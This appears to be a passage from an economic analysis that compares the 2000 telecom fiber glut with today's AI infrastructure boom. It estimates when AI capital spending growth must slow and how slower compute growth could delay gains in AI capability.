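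Carriers more than doubled the length of their routes anyway. Even if new routes had no more strands than old ones, the network's potential capacity grew about 45-fold, two to three times as much as traffic needed. But if traffic had doubled every hundred days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold, and a 45-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. The false growth rate therefore hid how much the falling cost of capacity was adding to the glut.

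By 2002 carriers were using only 2.7 percent of the installed fiber in the United States, according to an estimate by the research firm TeleGeography that Dreazen reports. This figure exaggerates the waste, because extra strands cost little while a trench is open and digging it up again later costs far more. A sensible carrier would have installed strands it did not expect to use for years, but would not have dug a new trench beside several that already had plenty of unused fiber.

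Carriers disputed that there was a glut. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) reports an industry argument that more than 63 percent of routes between major American cities were at or near capacity. This counted only "lit" fiber, which already had lasers attached. Carriers light a fiber only when they need it, so the figure could be correct even if much of the installed fiber was unused. Prices were already falling fast, which would have been unlikely if capacity had been scarce.

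### The collapse in spending

Doms finds that publicly traded telecom carriers raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, about 1.2 percent of US GDP. It fell to $49 billion in 2002, a drop of 60 percent in two years. Spending had grown by an average of only 21 percent a year during the boom, much more slowly than hyperscaler capex, so a sharp fall can occur even without especially fast growth beforehand.

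Undersea cables followed a similar path with a short delay. The cost of the cables that entered service each year rose from $1.4 billion in 1998 to $13.0 billion in 2001, then fell to $1.2 billion in 2003, according to Lightwave's *Submarine cable construction boom finally over, says TeleGeography*. The peak came after the stock market had begun to fall because companies finished cables they had already started.

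Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95 percent of their value, and telecom companies as a whole lost roughly $2 trillion. Suppliers also lost money. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, reported a $50.6 billion loss for a single year, mostly because it had bought other companies at boom prices.

WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest American company to do so until then. By September, its known accounting irregularities exceeded $7.4 billion. It had recorded some of the everyday fees it paid other carriers as long-term investment, which spread the expense over many years and made its profits look larger.

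### Prices during and after the bust

The price of capacity between major American and European cities fell about 70 percent a year for three years, according to Internet News' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* The annual price of a line between New York and Los Angeles fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to less than $150,000 in early 2002. If traffic doubles while its unit price falls 70 percent, carriers' revenue from it falls 40 percent.

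These declines soon slowed. The table shows how much slower they were later in the decade, using figures from IP Carrier's *IP Backbone Traffic* (2010) and TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2012* (2012).

| Capacity | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Between major US and European cities | about 1999–2002 | 70% |
| Internet connections in major hub cities | 2007–2010 | 25% |
| Hong Kong–Tokyo | 2007–2011 | at least 17% |
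| London–New York | 2007–2011 | almost none |

A forecaster who extrapolated the first row would have expected prices to fall 170,000-fold in ten years. If prices decline by 25 percent a year, they fall 18-fold in that time.

A price that falls 70 percent a year for three years ends at about 1/37 of its starting level. Engineering explains only part of that decline. At one extreme, if carriers' entire cost per bit had fallen as fast as the best multiplexing systems improved before 2000, engineering would account for about 60 percent of the decline on a log scale. That estimate is too high, because trenches, buildings and repair crews did not improve as fast as lasers. At the other extreme, *Prices for Communications Equipment* (Byrne and Corrado, 2015) finds that the quality-adjusted price of American-made communications equipment fell an average of 9.8 percent a year from 1985. At that rate,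 engineering would account for only 9 percent of the decline.

The rest of the price decline came mostly from distressed selling. Carriers that needed cash to pay their lenders would accept nearly any price, like railroads with too little traffic. Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse* notes that many early entrants matched newer rivals' price cuts one for one.

The price collapse also ended too suddenly for engineering to have been its main cause. Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* shows that the price of a New York to Los Angeles line rose 27 percent between June and September 2002, as some established carriers found that customers would pay more for a stable supplier. Many people feared that carriers would emerge from bankruptcy without debt and start another price war. Lightwave's *Bankrupt carriers avoiding price wars, according to TeleGeography research*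 (2003) found that they had not started one. By then construction had stopped and mergers were reducing the number of sellers.

Traffic kept growing throughout, though more slowly than before. CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* (2008) gives competing estimates of annual growth, 50 to 60 percent and 50 to 100 percent, and IP Carrier reports 54 percent for 2010. Customers' use of international capacity grew 49-fold from 2002 to 2011, or about 1.5-fold a year.

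Better equipment let carriers supply much of this growth without building new lines. They raised transatlantic capacity from 7.5 to 16 terabits per second between 2007 and 2011 entirely by upgrading old cables. Suppliers had kept up their research at first. By Doms's figures, companies' spending on communications equipment research rose from $11.1 billion in 2000 to $15.2 billion in 2001, while carriers were cutting their orders. Even so, annual progress in multiplexing slowed from 2.1-fold before 2000 to about 1.6-fold in the next few years.

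The London–New York route complicates the hypothesis that unit prices keep falling after spending stops. In late 2002, a line of 155 megabits per second cost about $6,000 a month. By 2009, a line with 64 times the capacity cost about $14,000 a month. Large lines have always been cheaper per bit, so a fair comparison requires estimating what the larger line would have cost in 2002. If quadrupling capacity multiplied the price by 2.5 at that time, it would have cost about $94,000 a month. On that estimate, the price fell about 24 percent a year, but nearly all of the decline came before 2007.

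Prices on this route had probably fallen so far below the full cost of a cable that they had little room to fall further. An analyst quoted in Computerwoche's *Trans-Atlantic Internet cables may be filled by 2014* said that prices were too low to justify building a new cable, and no company opened another transatlantic cable until 2015. Prices kept falling on Asian routes, where companies were still building. After a glut, engineers can keep lowering costs for years while buyers see little benefit, because the glut has already pushed prices below cost.

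### How the AI boom compares

AI companies are using the capacity they buy. Rents for older chips stopped falling in 2026, whereas bandwidth prices were collapsing even before the fiber boom ended. High use alone is weaker evidence against a surplus than it seems, as the carriers' argument about lit fiber shows. Few owners would leave an expensive AI chip idle, so a surplus would probably appear first as lower rents. By late November 2026, there were only early signs of such a decline.

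AI developers' growth is also better documented. Anthropic's revenue appears in a public filing, whereas the traffic claim came from a company that confused capacity with use. WorldCom filed accounts too, so a filing doesn't guarantee accuracy, but an honest mistake is more likely than fraud. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to mid-2026, slightly faster than the traffic claim implied for the internet. By the third quarter, the pace had slowed to 4.4-fold a year. A company that ordered compute two years ahead, expecting 14-fold annual growth, would order ten times what it needed if growth were 4.4-fold instead.

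Many of the fiber builders had no other business, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could pay for a failed data center out of profits from software, advertising or retail. That makes bankruptcy less likely for the largest companies, but they could still cut spending. Doms divides the carriers into five groups, including the established local telephone companies, and all five made sizable cuts by 2002. AI companies are also borrowing more, and their suppliers now back them with equity and guarantees, much as Lucent backed its customers with loans.

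Better algorithms could add to an AI glut much as multiplexing added to the fiber glut, because they let existing chips do more useful work. Hardware progress would add to it less directly, because new chips don't make old ones faster. Epoch AI's median estimate is that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is faster than capacity per fiber grew. This progress supports demand for chips if customers respond to cheaper AI by using much more of it, as they have so far. Otherwise, developers could have ordered several times as many chips as they need.

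Fiber lasts for decades, so carriers could wait for traffic to catch up. Much of the fiber from around 2000 probably never carried data because better fiber replaced it, but some carriers pulled the new fiber through empty pipes they had buried during the boom. AI companies could similarly reuse buildings and power connections, but the chips wear out too soon.

The short life of chips would also end a glut sooner. Suppose a slump left the industry with three times as much computing power as customers wanted, and use then grew 1.5-fold a year, as internet traffic did after the fiber bust. Customers would need all of that computing power in less than three years, or sooner if old chips wore out in the meantime. Chipmakers could then expect new orders much earlier than cable builders did, but the investors who had paid for the surplus would own chips near the end of their useful lives.

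## When AI spending growth must slow

The fiber boom ended when telecom carriers were spending only about 1.2 percent of US GDP, so a boom can stop long before it strains an economy. AI spending could also stop growing at almost any time. The size of the economy sets only the latest date by which growth must slow, and that date depends on how large a share of output AI spending can reach.

### Deriving the date

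Suppose AI spending is *S* dollars this year and grows by a factor *g* each year, while economic output is *Y* dollars and grows by a factor *h*. After *t* years, spending is *Sg*<sup>*t*</sup> and output is *Yh*<sup>*t*</sup>. If spending can't exceed a share *s* of output, it reaches that ceiling when

*S* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *s* × *Y* × *h*<sup>*t*</sup>

Dividing both sides by *S* and by *h*<sup>*t*</sup> gives (*g*/*h*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *sY*/*S*. Taking logarithms then gives

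*t* = ln(*sY*/*S*) / ln(*g*/*h*)

For *S*, TrendForce's forecast of $957 billion in 2026 capex by nine cloud companies is a reasonable starting point. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026 and $158.4 trillion in 2031, at market exchange rates and including inflation, so *h* is 1.046. AI spending is therefore about 0.76 percent of world output in 2026. TrendForce expects capex to grow 2.06-fold in 2026 and 1.6-fold in 2027, which gives two values for *g*.

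With a ceiling of 5 percent of output, for example, spending could rise to $6.3 trillion at 2026 output, 6.6 times its current level. If spending grows 1.6-fold a year and output grows 4.6 percent a year, spending reaches the ceiling in ln(6.6) / ln(1.6/1.046) = 1.89 / 0.425 = 4.4 years. The dates in the table are measured from the middle of 2026.

| Ceiling (share of world output) | Ceiling at 2026 output | Spending grows 1.6-fold a year | Spending grows 2.06-fold a year |
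|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.5 trillion | 2.3 years (late 2028) | 1.4 years (late 2027) |
| 5% | $6.3 trillion | 4.4 years (late 2030) | 2.8 years (spring 2029) |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | 6.1 years (mid-2032) | 3.8 years (spring 2030) |

Doubling the ceiling on AI's share of world output delays the date when spending growth must slow by ln 2 / ln(*g*/*h*) years, whatever the original ceiling. The delay is 1.6 years at the slower growth rate and one year at the faster rate. Raising the ceiling from 5 to 10 percent therefore moves the date by less than two years.

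Errors in the starting figure make just as little difference. Some of the $957 billion pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses $155 billion, the 2022 capex of the five largest American builders, as the level before the boom. Subtracting that from *S* delays the dates in the slower case by about five months. Counting only AI servers, which are about half of capex, delays them by 1.6 years.

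The growth of the world economy matters even less. If output grew 7 percent a year instead of 4.6 percent, spending that grows 1.6-fold a year would reach the 5 percent ceiling only three months later. The IMF has since raised its forecast of real growth in 2027 from 3.2 to 3.4 percent, too small a change to affect the table. But the new forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

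The date depends most on how fast spending grows. If capex grows 1.6-fold in 2027 and 1.3-fold a year afterward, it reaches 5 percent of world output in early 2034, more than three years later than in the table. But a forecaster who assumes 1.3-fold growth has already assumed most of the slowdown.

### How large past booms became

Past booms suggest how large a share of national output might be acceptable to investors. The table compares peak yearly investment with national GDP. The figures for British railways and the lower figure for American railroads come from Odlyzko and Ahamed. The higher railroad figure is an estimate by the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, reported by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The housing figure comes from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo.

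| Boom | Year | Share of national GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3% |
| US housing | 2005 | 6.6% |
| US railroads | around 1872 | nearly 5% to 6% |
| US telecom | around 2000 | 1.0% to 1.5% |
| Largest US cloud companies | 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% |
| Largest US cloud companies | 2027 (forecast) | 3.1% to 3.4% |

AI spending has already passed the telecom boom but is still below the housing and railway booms. Electrification has no comparable peak figure, but the economics newsletter Apricitas ranks the AI boom well above it as a share of the American economy.

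The AI figures overstate how much of American output goes into AI, because they divide the companies' worldwide capex by US GDP alone. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI investment inside the United States was only about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, when the hyperscalers' worldwide capex was about 2 percent. The lower estimate excludes both data centers abroad and ordinary computer purchases. To exclude the latter, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases and attributes only the spending above it to AI. It then adds data-center construction and networking equipment.

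National peaks are much smaller as shares of world output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so AI capex at 7.3 percent of US GDP would be only 1.8 percent of world output. The 2 percent ceiling is therefore about the highest these precedents support if American companies and their investors pay for nearly everything. To reach 5 percent, the whole world would have to invest in AI at about the rate the United States once invested in railroads. None of these booms is a precedent for 10 percent, even within one country.

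Comparing AI spending with total investment gives a similar result. Wachter and Wachter estimate that capex by the five largest US builders will equal 19 percent of US private fixed investment in 2027, up from 7 percent in 2025. British railways took half of national investment at their peak. Half of US private fixed investment in 2027 would be about $2.8 trillion, or 2.2 percent of world output. If capex kept growing 1.6-fold a year, it would pass that level in 2029.

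Vanguard measures how much each industry's share of GDP rose during its boom, rather than the share at the peak. The booms look much more alike by this measure, with rises of about 1.3 percentage points each for railroads and postwar car manufacturing, about 1.2 each for telecom and oil, and about 1.1 so far for AI. But a rise of only 1.3 points is hard to reconcile with a railroad peak near 5 percent of GDP, unless railroads already accounted for almost 4 percent when the boom began or Vanguard is measuring a different episode.

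AI spending's share of US GDP is also rising unusually fast. Slok expects it to gain about 0.85 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 points during the fastest part of the housing boom and 0.15 points for telecom. Housing investment then fell from 6.2 percent of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0 percent at the end of 2008. Slok warns that AI spending could fall as fast as it rose.

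Financial analysts expect growth to slow well before spending reaches any of these ceilings. According to Slok, their average forecast in August 2026 put hyperscaler capex at about 3 percent of US GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. Spending would then grow no faster than the economy, although the formula doesn't require it to level off that soon. Analysts' forecasts have been too low before, and TrendForce has since raised its forecast for 2027.

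Competition could also push spending above what its returns justify. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI companies as competing for a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, each company invests more than would be best for the economy as a whole, which makes the boom more likely to end abruptly. In that case, spending might rise quickly toward a ceiling and then fall without leveling off.

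### Earlier ceilings

Earlier forecasters usually set a ceiling on the cost of a single training run. In 2018, Carey set it at 1 percent of US GDP, about $200 billion. Compute for the largest runs was then growing more than 11-fold a year. If that growth had continued and hardware had improved 1.4-fold a year, the cost of a run would have risen from $10 million to $200 billion in under five years.

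Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI also capped spending on the largest training run at about 1 percent of US GDP, but assumed it would climb much more slowly, from about $1 billion in 2025. In CSET's 2022 report, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser expected the compute trend to become unsustainable within the decade.

No known training run has come close to Carey's ceiling. Grok 4 cost roughly $700 million in 2025, which is less than half a percent of that ceiling and not far from Cotra's starting figure. Growth in training compute slowed from more than 11-fold a year to about fivefold. Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the early pace couldn't last, but growth slowed while spending was still tiny compared with the economy, and then continued for years. Cloud capex is much closer to its possible ceilings than training costs were in 2018.

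### When leading developers run out of other companies' chips

A leading developer's compute growth can slow before the industry's does. Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry only until they use most of its chips. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that bill kept tripling each year while total capex grew 1.6-fold annually, it would pass total capex in less than five years. Compute bills and capex measure different things, but the comparison shows why their growth rates must converge.

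After that, the leading developers' compute can grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. You calculates that if computation per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, capex would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or 13 percent of world output. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

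When the slowdown comes depends on how quickly the two companies take over chips from others. Google and Meta will not rent all of their chips to a competitor, so the two companies cannot get 100 percent of the supply, which would bring the slowdown forward. But total capex is now growing faster than You's forecast of 70 percent a year for 2026. That gives the leading developers more room to grow, although higher memory prices account for part of the increase.

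### Longer waits for each expansion

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, since nobody knows what it would earn. They would rather fund a smaller expansion and see how the resulting models sell before deciding on the next one. Each increase in scale also requires a new kind of construction, which lengthens the wait.

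| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Time before it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
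| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Longer waits would slow growth if investors funded one tenfold expansion at a time and waited for its results before funding another. Compute would then grow 3.2-fold a year if each expansion took two years, but only 1.6-fold if each took five.

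Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Longer waits would delay it until around 2035, because they add up from one expansion to the next.

The first year of evidence goes against Edelman and Ho's forecast. OpenAI plans to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025, so its spending growth has sped up. Investors evidently didn't wait to see returns from each expansion before funding the next. They could see revenue from existing models rising quickly, and developers signed contracts for several years of capacity at once. Edelman and Ho had said their forecast could fail if investors got better early evidence about returns or if construction became faster. xAI, for instance, completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

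The argument is stronger for chip factories, which the industry has only recently needed. A developer can rent an existing data center from a competitor, but the industry as a whole can't rent a chip factory that nobody has built. As the memory shortage shows, long construction times may now do more than spending to limit how much computing power companies can buy.

### How much one training system can cost

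Nesov's forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* is based on the cost of the largest AI training systems. A system with 100,000 H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and its 2026 successor in Abilene, Texas, was expected to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At that growth rate, about 2.35-fold a year, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure barely plausible, and considers the second out of reach unless AI becomes far more capable and commercially successful by then.

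That limit looks less firm than it did when Nesov wrote in 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a $140 billion system would need 3.7 gigawatts, and OpenAI internally forecasts that it will have at least 10 gigawatts of total capacity in 2027. A $770 billion system would need about 20 gigawatts and would cost half the capex that TrendForce expects from nine companies in 2027. A developer could spread such a system over several sites and pay for it in rent over a period of years.

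But moving the limit doesn't change Nesov's date much. When costs grow 2.35-fold a year, doubling the amount investors will pay postpones the slowdown by only ten months. The condition attached to the forecast is more uncertain. Nesov expects the slowdown if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 makes that less certain than it was.

### If AI makes the economy larger

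All of these forecasts treat the economy as something that AI spending uses up. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, AI spending also makes the economy grow. Investment buys compute and research, which allow AI to perform more of the tasks that people do. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. GATE's simulations can therefore justify investment far above any historical ceiling. According to Edelman and Ho, the model implies that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be optimal, a result they call dubious. That sum is about a fifth of world output in 2025 and 26 times the capex forecast for 2026.

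Wages make up roughly half of the income that an economy produces, or about $63 trillion of world output in 2026. If an investment of $6.3 trillion, the 5 percent ceiling, let AI do a tenth of that work at little further cost, the work done each year would be worth as much as the whole investment. An investor who was sure of this would consider even 10 percent of output a low ceiling.

The conclusion rests on several strong assumptions:

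- More compute, combined with better algorithms, eventually automates every kind of task in the model. GATE leaves out shortages of training data and treats the set of tasks as fixed.
- A planner who cares about everyone's consumption decides how much to invest. Real investors count only the returns they can keep, and competition may pass most of the benefit on to customers, as it did with railways.
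- In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will require. An optional version adds uncertainty, which the model's developers expect to reduce investment.
- The economy can expand its stock of chips and data centers at a cost that rises with speed. Edelman and Ho point out that the model doesn't explicitly include the years that factories and power plants take to build.

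Uncertainty probably explains most of the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending. An investor who gives full automation a small chance has reason to invest more than past booms would suggest, but also to spend in stages and stop if early results disappoint. GATE is therefore better evidence that the ceiling on spending could rise than that spending will soon reach it.

Wachter and Wachter instead start from actual investment and infer the growth that would justify it. They assume that cloud companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. On that assumption, the AI sector must become 2.7 times as productive as it was before the boom to justify the capex expected in 2027. They then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years around the end of the decade.

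| Scenario | Further jumps | Total extra US GDP by 2030 | AI investment afterward (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | none | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | one | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | two | 58% | $3,192 billion |

In the moderate scenario, investment falls about 60 percent from the $1,090 billion expected in 2027, even though the investors were right about AI. Companies build quickly after a jump in productivity because they have too few data centers to take advantage of it. Once they have caught up, they only need to replace old equipment. In the transformative scenario, spending stays close to its 2027 level. Spending keeps growing substantially only in the singularity scenario, which has a one-in-four chance under the paper's assumptions. Spending could therefore stop growing around 2030 even without a bust or a ceiling on its share of GDP.

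The paper's weakness is that it infers productivity from the decisions of investors who may be wrong. The same method, applied to Britain in 1847, would have wrongly implied that railways were about to become extremely profitable. The scenarios describe what companies' spending implies if the companies are investing rationally, so the scenarios can't be evidence that the companies are right.

A larger economy alone would delay the ceiling only slightly. If AI raised output by 58 percent and the maximum share of output invested in AI stayed the same, spending that grows 1.6-fold a year would reach the ceiling only about 13 months later. To postpone the slowdown by much more, AI would have to keep the economy growing much faster or lead people to invest a far larger share of what they produce. Even in the singularity scenario, AI investment is only about 7 percent of the enlarged American economy,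 close to the peak share for British railways.

### Compute after spending levels off

The stock of compute would keep growing for several years after spending leveled off, at a pace that depends on how fast chips improve. The next table assumes that spending stops growing after rising 1.7-fold a year, that computation per dollar had been rising 1.49-fold a year, and that chips last five years. The columns show how many times larger the stock becomes under different assumptions about later chips.

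| Years after spending levels off | Chips improve 1.4-fold a year | Chips improve 1.2-fold a year | Chips stop improving | Old trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 104 |

The differences are small at first, but chip progress matters a great deal over five years. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the stock after five years is nine times its original size but only 9 percent of what the old trends would have produced. It would need another seven years to reach the level those trends would have reached in five.

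If AI spending stayed at a fixed share of world output rather than a fixed dollar amount, it would grow 4.6 percent a year. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, the amount of compute bought each year would then grow 1.46-fold annually.

Leading developers could lessen the slowdown in training compute growth by diverting compute from serving customers, but they would lose revenue just as investors became less willing to fund them.

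### How much slower AI progress might be

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model links slower compute growth to what AI can do. It uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon *Y* a function of training compute *C* and a multiplier *A* for the quality of algorithms:

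*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. That rate is steady only if *E*<sup>*λ*</sup> and *A*<sup>*β*</sup> grow equally fast, so in the long run the growth rate of *A* is *λ*/*β* times that of *E*.

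Slower compute growth slows progress in two ways, by making training runs smaller and by allowing fewer experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of compute and past trends were steady, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. In OpenAI's record, the time horizon and compute have grown at nearly the same rate. Under these assumptions, if compute grew only 1.46-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every 22 months instead of every seven.

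Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained about 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, but less after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. Two families are limited evidence for forecasts well beyond the compute those models used.

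If compute growth slows from around 2028, as OpenAI projects, agents that complete month-long tasks half of the time would arrive four years later, in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years, because that goal is further away and more of the progress toward it has to happen after the slowdown. These dates extend a trend measured up to 2025, and faster progress since then would make them earlier.

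The most important assumption is that compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. If AI systems doing research can replace compute-heavy experiments with better ideas, the delays could be much shorter or disappear. An extension of the model adds human researchers and gives the same result only if growth in their number slows along with growth in compute. Growth in the number of AI systems doing research might not slow in that way, but these systems also run on chips, so they would compete with experiments for a limited supply.

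The model also assumes that progress responds to compute immediately. A commenter on Nesov's forecast expects a lag, because companies take time to learn how to use larger training runs and can use their existing chips better once they stop expanding. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding compute and staff altogether, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. On that view, a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI models only around 2031 or 2032.
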